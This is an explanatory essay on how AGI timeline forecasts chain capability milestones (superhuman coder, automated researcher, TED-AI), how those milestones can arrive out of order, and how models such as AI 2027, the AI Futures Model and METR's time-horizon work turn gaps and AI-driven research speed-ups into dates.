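# How AI Capabilities That Arrive Out of Order Affect AGI Timeline Forecasts

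## Capability ladders and the ways progress can break their order

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Because definitions differ, researchers who forecast its arrival often replace the single term with a sequence of narrower milestones: an AI that takes over programming, then one that takes over AI research, then one that beats experts at nearly everything. Such a sequence is called a capability ladder, and it ranks AI abilities in the order they are expected to arrive. Each milestone is a rung, the time between two rungs is a gap, and the last rung is the endpoint, whose date people want to know. A chained forecast dates the endpoint by adding up the estimated gaps, so it depends on the rungs arriving in the listed order.

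Google DeepMind researchers published a ladder of AI capability, the Levels of AGI, in 2023. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from the same company, treats the levels as stages on a path toward general intelligence. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the six levels in a table, with separate columns for narrow and general systems. Level 0 is no AI, Level 4 ("Virtuoso") means performing at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and Level 5 means outperforming every human. The table places Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat champions at chess and Go, at Level 4 among narrow systems, but marks Level 4 for general systems as "not yet achieved." AI can evidently reach a high level in one skill while remaining far lower in others.

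A ranking like this contains no dates. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) chose Level 4 as the kind of AI their safety plan should cover, and separately said it was plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030. The order could be right even if the timing is wrong, and vice versa. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the rungs are. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated three successive gaps between an AI that codes better than any human and one vastly better than people at everything. Their central estimates were 4, 19 and 95 years, assuming that only humans did the research and had no extra computing power.

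### The milestones

Those estimates come from AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group whose chained forecasts are the most detailed available. Four of the group's milestones matter most here. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) defined the superhuman coder (SC) in *Timelines Forecast*. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress that replaced the earlier forecasts, introduced the Automated Coder (AC) and gave new tests for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give the plainest definition of AC in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the plainest definition of SAR in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

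| Milestone | Wording | Detailed test |
|---|---|---|
| SC | Can do "any coding tasks that the best AGI company engineer does", much faster and more cheaply | On 5% of the company's computing budget, 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer |
| AC | The company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than give up AI for that work | On 5% of the computing budget, as productive alone as the human coders would be with no AI |
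| SAR | The company "would rather fire all their human researchers" than have the world's best researchers without AI | On 1% of the computing budget, judges research as well as a staff made up entirely of top researchers; must also qualify as an AC |
| TED-AI | "At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, can automate 95% of US remote jobs, though not all at once |

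The AC and SAR tests compare AI working without people to people working without AI. A company might pass the AC point and keep every engineer, because people and AI together could still beat either alone. AC is also easier to reach than SC, because it no longer requires 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. The definition of SAR changed in the same way. In the April 2025 version, an SAR had to be 30 times faster and more numerous than human researchers. Since December 2025, it has only had to match the productivity of the best ones. Anyone comparing an old SAR forecast with a new one has to check which definition each one uses. Most of what follows uses TED-AI as the endpoint, which is also how the AI Futures Project defines "AGI" when it charts changes in its own forecasts.

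### Measures of progress

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into implementing experiments, which is mostly coding, and selecting them. Selecting them takes research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from the results. This is why the ladder has separate rungs for a coder and a researcher.

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work. An uplift of 2 means that engineers finish in one week what would otherwise take them two. Speeding up one activity speeds up the whole project by less. Suppose coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes it 100 times as fast. The project still needs 50.5% of its old time, so it goes only about twice as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that an SC would speed up coding about a hundredfold but algorithmic progress only fivefold, because experiments, analysis and discussion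 would be bottlenecks. Lifland and colleagues stress that, for the same reason, a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall AI progress is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for how well algorithms use it. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the computation, a company that adopts it and keeps its computation constant doubles its effective compute. Judging whether two methods reach the same ability requires a measure of capability. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use effective compute to set the point at which AC arrives, but they concede that it is undefined until someone picks such a measure. Because effective compute is a single number, a model based on it can let coding and research taste improve at different rates only by giving each skill its own curve.

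Time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The standard measurements are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating task length to the AI's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them. It also does not carry over to other kinds of work, where horizons can differ by orders of magnitude. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

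Forecasters describe uncertainty with a few statistical terms. Suppose a simulation has five equally likely futures, in which the coder milestone is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 years away. The median is the middle value, 3 years. The average is 4 years, because the one long delay raises it. Four of the five values are 4 or less, so 4 years is the 80th percentile; the median is the 50th. The standard deviation, about 3.2 years here, measures how far values typically lie from the average. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two quantities are large together. If the gap after that milestone lasts 1, 1, 2, 2 and 5 years in the same five futures, its correlation with the first gap is close to 1. The correlation would be 0 if the two gaps had no straight-line relationship. Lifland and Jurkovic give their gaps a positive correlation because they reason that if one capability proves hard to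 achieve, the others probably will too.

Published forecasts are often as lopsided as the example. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the 10th percentile for AC at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. The 80% interval between the 10th and 90th percentiles extends 5 years below the median and more than 50 years above it.

### How an order can break

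In a true inversion, AI reaches a later rung before an earlier one, with both rungs fixed in advance and judged by the same standard. Coding is usually ranked below research taste, so an AI that chose experiments as well as the best scientists but still needed human programmers to carry them out would invert the order. This is plausible because tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Human intuitions about difficulty are therefore a poor guide to which skill AI will master first.

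An inversion and a skipped rung look the same on the day the higher rung arrives. After an inversion the lower rung arrives late, whereas a skipped rung may never arrive, perhaps because nobody needs it any more. SC is a good candidate for skipping because it strictly requires thirty times the agents at thirty times the speed, on a twentieth of the budget, and a company could automate its research with AI that never meets that standard. Some forecasters remove a rung in advance. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), for example, treats software engineering and research taste as one skill, which merges the coder and researcher milestones.

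Often neither rung has a clear date because AI climbs both over several years. METR found that GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It had only partly reached the rung "can do two-hour tasks". When two such rungs overlap, their order can depend on the threshold chosen. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of coding AI can do unaided rises from 10% in 2025 to 90% in 2031, and the share of experiment selection rises from 10% in 2027 to 90% in 2030. Coding then reaches 10% two years before experiment selection but reaches 90% a year after it.

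A related case is the apparent inversion, in which the choice of threshold creates the disorder. A ladder's lower rung might be completing half-hour tasks 80% of the time, and its higher rung completing four-hour tasks 50% of the time. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, so it reached the higher rung and just missed the lower one. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, reached only the lower rung. It would be rash to call this an inversion in what AI can do, because the 80% horizons differ by only five minutes and even the 50% estimates have wide, overlapping error ranges.

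Changing the test can have the same effect. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The newer GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had only a figure from the old test, 173 minutes. Comparing those two numbers would make GPT-5 look better, though it had done worse on the old test. The kind of task matters even more. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), 50% horizons on software tasks with easily checked results are around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while on typical internal tasks at AI companies they are a third to a half as long. An AI with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about 200 hours on the easily checked tasks and three to five hours on the internal ones. Whether it has reached a rung labelled "week-long software projects" therefore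 depends on the kind of project.

Even task length is an imperfect measure of difficulty. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) ranks ten models by their success on short tasks and on very long ones, and the two orders differ substantially. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 39% of long tasks but 50% of very long ones, possibly because the longest tasks split into steps that suited it.

Whether a rung has been reached can depend as much on who measures it as on what they measure. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff put coding uplift at fourfold on average. METR's outside study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Daniel Kokotajlo considered both results in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update and settled on an estimate of 2. A rung set at threefold uplift would count as reached according to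 the staff survey but far from reached according to METR's study.

Ladders can also get the order wrong by mixing what AI can do with what people do with it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates technical capability from deployment and from changes in society. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. If a ladder places "most firms have stopped hiring programmers" below "AI outperforms top researchers", the higher rung may well come first because firms are slow to change.

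### Orders that hold by definition

Some milestones cannot arrive out of order because of how they are defined. An SAR must be able to do all the work of AI research, including coding, so Kokotajlo and Lifland note that SC "cannot come after" SAR as they define the two. Under the newer definitions, every SAR must qualify as an AC, so AC cannot come after SAR either. These orders are guaranteed only when both milestones come from the same set of definitions. An SAR under the newer definition need not have the speed and numbers of an SC, so it could arrive before one.

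In symbols, the researcher's date is the later of two others:

$$T_{\text{SAR}} = \max(T_{\text{coding}},\ T_{\text{taste}})$$

If AI matches top researchers' taste in 2027 and takes over all coding in 2029, the superhuman coder (SC) and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) both arrive in 2029. The milestones stay in order with no gap between them, even though people could have been using AI's research taste for two years before it could do all the coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for something close to this when they gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be an SAR, or very close to one. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the first SC would have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company.

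Lifland and Jurkovic used the same device for the milestones leading to SC. The first is a top score on a benchmark of research engineering tasks. Each later milestone repeats the one before and adds a difficulty, starting with very large codebases, then work without ready-made tests, then several interacting projects, and so on up to the required cost and speed. Every milestone is "strictly harder" than the last, so AI must pass them in sequence, but the abilities themselves need not arrive in that order. An AI might cope well with vague instructions before it can handle half a million lines of code, yet it would not reach the milestone for vague instructions until it could do both. Seeing such milestones arrive in order is therefore no evidence that the forecaster understood which skills were hard.

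The step from SAR to TED-AI has no such guarantee. The TED-AI test requires automating 95% of remote jobs, and AI researchers are such a small fraction of the workforce that their jobs could all fall in the remaining 5%. An AI could therefore pass the test and still be worse at research than the best AI researchers. Forecasters place SAR first because they expect automated research to produce the broader ability.

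### The roles a rung can play

How much a broken order matters depends on whether the skipped rung is a prerequisite for the next one or just a capability that people expected to come first. It is easy to mistake the second kind for the first. Learning efficiently from little data is a contested case. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that moving from SC to SAR would be a scientific problem, for instance because a research scientist needs data-efficient learning and a coder does not. By December 2025, Kokotajlo doubted that AI needed human-level data efficiency to speed up research dramatically, because learning from a whole fleet of deployed agents might compensate. If that substitute worked, data-efficient learning would not be a prerequisite.

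A component is a part of the endpoint itself. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. A taxonomy doesn't imply that they will arrive in a particular order, but AGI isn't reached until the last of them arrives.

An accelerator is a capability that speeds up later progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder (SC) would multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 5, and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by 25, compared with humans working without AI. When an accelerator arrives early or late, the dates of later rungs shift too, even if AI could have reached those rungs without it.

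An indicator is only evidence of how far AI has progressed. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model uses time horizon to estimate when AC will arrive; after that, time horizon keeps growing but no longer affects the results. Sarma and colleagues propose using indicators, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own, as triggers for rethinking a forecast. If an indicator fails to appear on schedule, forecasters learn something from its absence, but that absence doesn't necessarily delay the endpoint.

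One rung can have several roles. Full coding ability is by definition a component of SAR, and by most estimates it is also an accelerator. Progress toward it is the indicator forecasters watch most closely. It is much less clear whether full coding ability is also a prerequisite for superhuman research taste, because an AI with excellent judgment and mediocre coding could still direct human engineers.

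## How a chain of milestones is turned into a date

The simplest way to date the next milestone is to number the milestones, work out how long AI has taken per milestone so far, and assume that pace will continue. In an invented example, milestone 1 arrived in year 0, milestone 2 in year 2, milestone 4 in year 2.5 and milestone 3 in year 3. There are at least three defensible ways to calculate a date for milestone 5 from these figures.

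| Treatment of the early rung | Average gap | Rung 5 due |
|---|---|---|
| Count from the highest rung reached | Rung 4 came 2.5 years after rung 1, three rungs below it: 0.83 years per rung | 2.5 + 0.83 = year 3.3 |
| Sort the arrivals by date and ignore the numbers | Four arrivals over 3 years: 1 year between arrivals | 3 + 1 = year 4 |
| Discard rung 4 as a fluke | Rung 3 came 3 years after rung 1: 1.5 years per rung, with two rungs to go | 3 + 3 = year 6 |

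In year 3, the remaining wait is either four months or three years, depending on the method. Had the rungs come in order on the same four dates, every method would have given year 4, and the problem would have gone unnoticed. The problem arises because the calculation treats rung numbers as distances when they are only ranks. Rung 4 is one unit above rung 3 only because the forecaster listed them next to each other. If the forecaster now split the step from rung 1 to rung 2 into two rungs, with no new progress in AI, the average gap in the first row would fall from 0.83 years to 0.63, and the next rung would be due ten weeks sooner.

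The AI 2027 forecasts of April 2025 estimated each gap between milestones separately, in months or years of work, instead of counting milestones. This avoids the numbering problem, but several other steps still depend on the order. The AI Futures Project replaced these forecasts with the AIFM in December 2025, but they are still a good example to examine because they include a published estimate for every gap.

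### Extending the time-horizon trend

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive. One has no named milestones between the present and SC. It starts from the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 minutes, sets the horizon an SC would need, and counts the doublings in between.

Jurkovic's central requirement was about 250 hours of human work, or ten doublings. Lifland's was ten working years, or 20,000 hours, which takes just over sixteen. At their central estimate of 4.5 months per doubling, that is 45 months for Jurkovic and 73 for Lifland. But both gave a large probability (40% and 45% respectively) to a trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In that case *n* doublings take

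$$t_n = 4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^n}{1 - 0.9}\ \text{months}$$

Ten doublings now take 29 months and sixteen take 37. Even infinitely many would take only 45, so on this trend the required horizon has little effect on the date. Lifland and Jurkovic then shortened these times to allow for AI speeding up its own development, added about 4 months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about a month because companies have better models in-house than the ones they've released. Both got a median of 2027.

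This method measures progress in doublings of the time horizon rather than by rank, so it cannot misuse ranks. The order of the milestones matters in two other places.

The first is the required horizon, which Lifland set at ten years on METR's kind of task, though he thought six months would be enough on real work. He set it higher partly because METR's tasks leave out difficulties that AI would meet in a company, especially poor feedback, and partly because the people METR timed weren't the very best. Going from six months to ten years takes more than four extra doublings, or about 19 months at the constant rate. If AI learned to cope with poor feedback before it could handle very long tasks, much of that time would be unnecessary.

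The other is the 4 months for speed and cost, which come last because the forecasters expected AI to match the best engineers before outpacing them. That order was already partly wrong, because on METR's tasks AI was roughly five times as fast as people and, on average, five to ten times cheaper. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore cut their allowance from 6.9 months to 4.

### The benchmark-and-gaps method

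Lifland preferred the second method, which is a true chained forecast. It starts with the date when AI "saturates" RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, about what they thought the best human would get with eight hours per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6. An S-shaped curve fitted to past top scores reached 1.5 during 2026.

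They then listed seven gaps between a saturated benchmark and SC. Two forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also estimated the gaps. The figures below are medians in months, with 80% intervals in brackets, assuming AI keeps progressing at its 2024 pace.

| Gap | What AI must newly manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long coding projects, with 80% success | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
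| Engineering complexity | Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | A vague description and no ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that interact | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialization | The exact projects an AI company pursues | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
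| Cost and speed | Thirty times the agents at thirty times the speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters roughly agree on the time-horizon gap, the only one with a long measured trend. The other gaps add up to 24.5 months for Lifland, 16.6 for Jurkovic and 61.9 for FutureSearch, so most of the disagreement comes from gaps that nobody could measure.

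None of these gaps can be zero. Lifland and Jurkovic gave all but the time-horizon gap a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve. A lognormal quantity is always positive and has a long right tail. They justified this by arguing that each milestone is harder than the last, but AI could still reach two at once if it could already handle whatever makes the later one harder.

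Adding the gaps is the first step of the method that depends on the milestones arriving in order. The sum is correct only if AI starts on each difficulty after finishing the one before. By Lifland's figures, AI would take 9 months to overcome large codebases and missing feedback one after the other, but 6 months if it made progress on both at the same time.

The sizes of the gaps also depend on the order of the milestones. Jurkovic first put the feedback gap at 12 to 24 months, then reduced it because an AI able to handle long projects in huge codebases would already have bridged about half of it. The final median was 3 months. Lifland made similar reductions. Each number therefore estimates the work remaining after the earlier milestones are reached. If AI learned to work without feedback first, forecasters would have to re-estimate both gaps, not just swap their rows in the table.

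The last step turns months of progress at the 2024 pace into calendar months. In the simulation, AI speeds up algorithmic research by a factor that grows as AI crosses the gaps. In Lifland and Jurkovic's example, the factor is 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at SC. They meant it to be 1.87 at the halfway point, but a programming error made it 3.06. Algorithms supply only half of the progress in this model, and additional computing power supplies the rest. The error therefore made overall AI progress at the halfway point twice as fast as in 2024, instead of 1.4 times as fast.

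The factor depends only on what fraction of the total distance AI has covered, not on which abilities it has gained. If the abilities most useful for research arrived last, the simulation would speed up research too soon.

Lifland's median for SC by this method was December 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. After allowing for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy, they settled on 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively.

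### Criticism of the gaps

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a physicist who blogs as titotal (2025), criticizes both methods at length. Its objections to the chain start with the first milestone, the saturation of RE-Bench. The simulation did not use the fitted RE-Bench curve, and each forecaster instead entered a range of saturation dates. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, far wider than the curve implied. Starting from a future milestone also meant that forecasters had to guess the time horizon and its doubling time on that unknown date, although METR had current measurements of both.

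titotal also found that the engineering-complexity gap contradicted the rest of the forecast. Lifland had treated the larger codebases as two more doublings of difficulty at three months each, and then halved the result. But the same forecast already had the time horizon doubling every three months at RE-Bench saturation, when AI could manage only 2.5-hour tasks. In the futures where doublings keep getting quicker, each would take little more than a month by the time AI reached month-long projects, so the gap should have been less than half as long.

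The more general complaint was that the gaps are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and that nobody can check them against data. This seems to me the strongest of the objections, and it

 applies equally to all three columns of the table. One gap shows how fragile the guesses were. In December 2025, Lifland corrected a mistake in the reasoning behind the cost-and-speed gap, whose median had been 6.9 months. The same evidence, handled properly, pointed to 8 months on one set of data and 23 on another.

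The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) rejects most of the critique but concedes much of this. It "basically" agrees that the RE-Bench stage had no point, which it blames on a shortage of time, and says the charge of inconsistency "might be true". It also credits titotal with exposing the programming error, and reports that correcting it made the time-horizon method's median date nine months later. It defends the use of guesses in models in general, because the alternative is to guess without a model.

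Their new model extends the time-horizon trend and then optionally adds a single gap, with no RE-Bench stage and no itemized gaps. This removes the assumption that AI learns to handle large codebases before vague instructions, but it also leaves the contents of the gap unspecified.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

In a separate takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland continue the chain from SC, which they assume arrives in March 2027. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), under its older definition. The one after that is the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher at the company. The last is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

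Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long people would take to cross each gap without AI. They then estimated how much AI at each end of the gap would speed up algorithmic progress, and simulated the calendar time. Brackets again show 80% intervals, except that the calendar range for SC to SAR runs from zero, which has a 15% chance, to the 90th percentile.

| Gap | Human labor only | Speed-up, start to end | Calendar time | Can it be zero? |
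|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years (1.5–10), if not zero | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years (0–0.95) | Yes, with 15% probability |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3–380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years (0.04–56) | No |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years (0.01 to over 100) | No |

A short calculation comes close to the calendar times. If the speed-up grows exponentially from $m_A$ to $m_B$ as the work proceeds, a gap that takes people $H$ years takes

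$$t = \frac{H}{\ln(m_B/m_A)}\left(\frac{1}{m_A} - \frac{1}{m_B}\right)$$

This gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.16 years. The simulated figure for SC to SAR is lower than 0.40 because it includes the 15% chance of no gap.

The step from SIAR to ASI needs 95 years of human labor, 24 times as much as the step from SC to SAR, yet it takes about half as long. It is faster only because the milestones that speed up research arrive first. With only an SC's fivefold speed-up, it would take 19 years.

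The speed-ups are rough estimates. For SC, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied several guesses, such as how much computing power better-tested experiments would save, and got 5.8. The same approach gave 417 for SAR. They thought that was too high and chose 25, because two calculations based on surveys of researchers gave 26 and 24. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland called the human-only durations the method's biggest weakness because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

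**SC to SAR.** The 4-year estimate combines several possibilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 25% chance that AI would need only new training environments, which would take people about 2 years to build. They gave a 30% chance that those environments would also need much more computation and a 30% chance of a scientific obstacle, with about 5 years for each. The remaining 15% is the chance of no gap, which allows for research taste arriving before full coding ability. This changes only the dates, because the speed-up still starts at 5 whether or not people were already using the AI's taste.

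**SAR to SIAR.** This estimate depends on a rung that isn't in the table, an AI as good as the company's median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the field would have accumulated about 10 years' worth of research by the time this AI arrived, and that people would need 5 more years to get from there to SAR. Accumulated research would then have grown by a factor of 1.5. Since SIAR lies twice as far up the scale of ability, they applied that factor twice:

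$$15 \times 1.5^2 - 15 \approx 19\ \text{years}$$

If the 5 years were 10, the answer would be $20 \times 2^2 - 20 = 60$ years. An error in placing the hidden milestone therefore grows with each later milestone.

They expected the automated median researcher to arrive up to about three months before SC, because excellent coding would compensate for below-average taste. They also noticed that a longer gap before SC should mean a shorter gap after it. The more taste the first SC has, the earlier AI must have matched the median researcher, and the less remains before SAR. An inversion in which coding is the last skill to arrive has the same effect, because SC comes late and SAR follows at once.

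**SIAR to ASI.** Kokotajlo and Lifland measured this gap in units of the step from SAR to SIAR. They allowed a little under one unit for surpassing the best people in the whole field rather than at one company. They added only half a unit for extending that ability from AI research to everything else, because they expected research skill to transfer to other fields. They rounded the total up to 1.5 units.

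Kokotajlo and Lifland report an argument by Erdil and Barnett, associated with the research group Epoch, that AI may instead automate AI research after most other work, because research takes such a broad set of abilities. In that case AI would already have crossed much of the half unit before SAR, and the forecast would count that part again at the end. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that companies have the strongest incentive to automate their own research and have plenty of data about it, and that coding had already proved unusually easy to automate. Those are decent reasons to expect AI research to be automated early, but they don't show that it has to be automated before other work can be.

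The takeoff forecast as a whole also depends on its starting date. Its result of roughly one year can't just be added to an SC date of 2035 because, as Lifland told AXRP, the time until full coding automation and the time after it are strongly correlated, so a later SC tends to mean a longer takeoff. But if SC were late only because coding had lagged behind taste, a later SC would tend to mean a shorter takeoff.

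### Why the most likely gaps add up to too early a date

Adding up the most likely length of each gap between milestones gives too early a date when the gaps are skewed to the right. A gap can be only a little shorter than its most likely length, since it can't be less than zero, but it can be many times longer.

Suppose each of three independent gaps between milestones has a 45% chance of lasting 1 year, a 35% chance of lasting 2 and a 20% chance of lasting 6. The most likely length of each gap is 1 year, so adding the most likely lengths puts the endpoint at year 3. But all three gaps last a single year only 9% of the time. The endpoint comes later in the other 91% of cases and never earlier. Its median date is year 6 and its average is just over year 7.

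The gaps in AI 2027 are much more skewed than that. A lognormal gap's most likely length is its median multiplied by $e^{-\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gap's logarithm. Lifland's feedback gap has a median of 6 months and an 80% interval of 0.8 to 45 months, so $\sigma$ is about 1.57. Its most likely length is half a month, while its average is about 21 months. For Lifland's six gaps after the time-horizon gap, the most likely lengths add up to 4 months, the medians to 24.5 and the averages to 68.

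Lifland and Jurkovic avoided this error by drawing a random length for every gap, adding the lengths up, and repeating this thousands of times. A reader can still make the error by treating the most likely year as the central forecast. In April 2025, Lifland's time-horizon method gave 2026 as the most likely year for SC and August 2027 as the median, while the gap method gave 2027 and December 2028. The scenario's SC date, March 2027, was earlier than both medians.

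Scenario writers face the same problem with events. Lifland told AXRP that listing the most likely thing at each point would be "a bit degenerate", because a drastic event with a 3% chance each month would never be listed. Over two years, such an event is slightly more likely than not to happen at least once.

Adding medians is safer but can still give a date that is too early. In the takeoff forecast, the median calendar times of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years add up to about nine months, which would put ASI in December 2027, but the simulated median was April 2028. Medians add up exactly if all the gaps are long or short together, but here one very long gap is enough to delay the endpoint, even if AI crosses the other two quickly.

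## Why the order matters more when AI speeds up AI research

In a forecast like AI 2027's, each milestone measures AI progress and also changes how fast the remaining work goes. That is how research that would take humans 95 years could take two months. If a milestone arrives out of order, the forecast's end date can change even though the same amount of work remains.

### Work-years and calendar years

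Suppose, with invented figures, that six work-years of research remain before the endpoint, where a work-year is what researchers would get done in a year without AI. The coder milestone comes after the first two work-years. With no speed-up, the endpoint arrives in six years. If research doubles in speed when the coder arrives, the first two work-years take two years and the other four take two more, so the endpoint arrives in four years.

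Now suppose AI makes research 1.5 times as fast from today and never speeds it up further. Six work-years then take 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4 years, the same as before, even if the coder milestone arrives just before the endpoint. After three years, researchers would have finished 4.5 work-years, compared with 4 in the future where the coder arrived on time. But a forecaster still waiting for the coder would think AI was at least a year behind schedule.

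If $m(t)$ is the speed of research at time $t$ relative to people working alone, and $W$ work-years remain, the endpoint arrives at the time $T$ for which

$$\int_0^T m(t)\,dt = W$$

This equation has no term for milestones. The date depends on accumulated speed, so the order of milestones matters only because it affects when the speed rises. Earlier speed-ups save more time. With six work-years remaining, doubling the speed today would save three years, while doubling it after the fifth work-year would save only six months.

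Counting in work-years also accounts for research getting harder, since the harder parts would take people longer too. The AI 2027 timelines model left this out and assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast for as long as the doubling lasted. Lifland explained on AXRP why this was a mistake. AI that sped up research a millionfold would transform the field today, but would achieve very little once algorithms were close to the limits of their efficiency.

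In December 2025, the AI Futures Project calculated the effect of this and other corrections. With every setting at its median, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that milestone. Revising settings, assuming slower growth in computing power and staff, and including computation for experiments each added about a year.

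### Bottlenecks

If AI does a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast, the whole goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If coding is half of the work and becomes instantaneous, $f/s$ falls to zero and the work as a whole goes at most twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work. METR's simplified timelines model uses this limit, $1/(1-f)$, throughout. It assumes that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research and development in January 2026, which makes people 1.33 to 2 times as productive.

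Limited computation for experiments also caps the speedup. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to run on a fixed number of chips, even instant coding can at most double its speed. Better research taste can shorten the wait, because a team that needs half as many experiments to learn something waits half as long. For this reason, Lifland told AXRP, he expects any very fast acceleration to come mostly from taste. He recalled that the AI Futures Model (AIFM) predicts that unlimited coding labor would speed up research about 15-fold, after which computation and taste would limit further gains.

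### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AIFM replaces the invented speeds above with equations. The AI Futures Project divides each simulation into three stages: automating coding, which ends with the Automated Coder (AC); automating research taste, which ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR); and the acceleration that follows. The same formulas apply in every stage. A reader summarized them in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the model's announcement. They start from effective compute, $E$, the product of training computation, $C$, and software efficiency, $S$:

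$$E = C \times S$$

In the first stage, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. By default the curve levels off at 105%, which is impossible as a share but lets the curve pass 100% at a finite level of effective compute, where AC arrives. In METR's simplified model, the curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so full automation never happens.

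The AIFM then adds up human and AI labor on each coding task and combines the tasks so that plentiful labor on one only slightly offsets a shortage on another. If AI does half the tasks at almost no cost and people move to the other half, the total is 2.8 times the original coding staff, whereas METR's rule would give exactly 2. Because a hundred coders working side by side achieve less than one coder working a hundred times as fast, the AIFM next takes roughly the square root, which reduces the 2.8 to 1.7.

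Coding labor and experiment computation together determine how many experiments a company can carry out. Writing $L$ for coding labor after the square root, $K$ for experiment computation (also adjusted for diminishing returns) and $X$ for the output of experiments:

$$X = \left(\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

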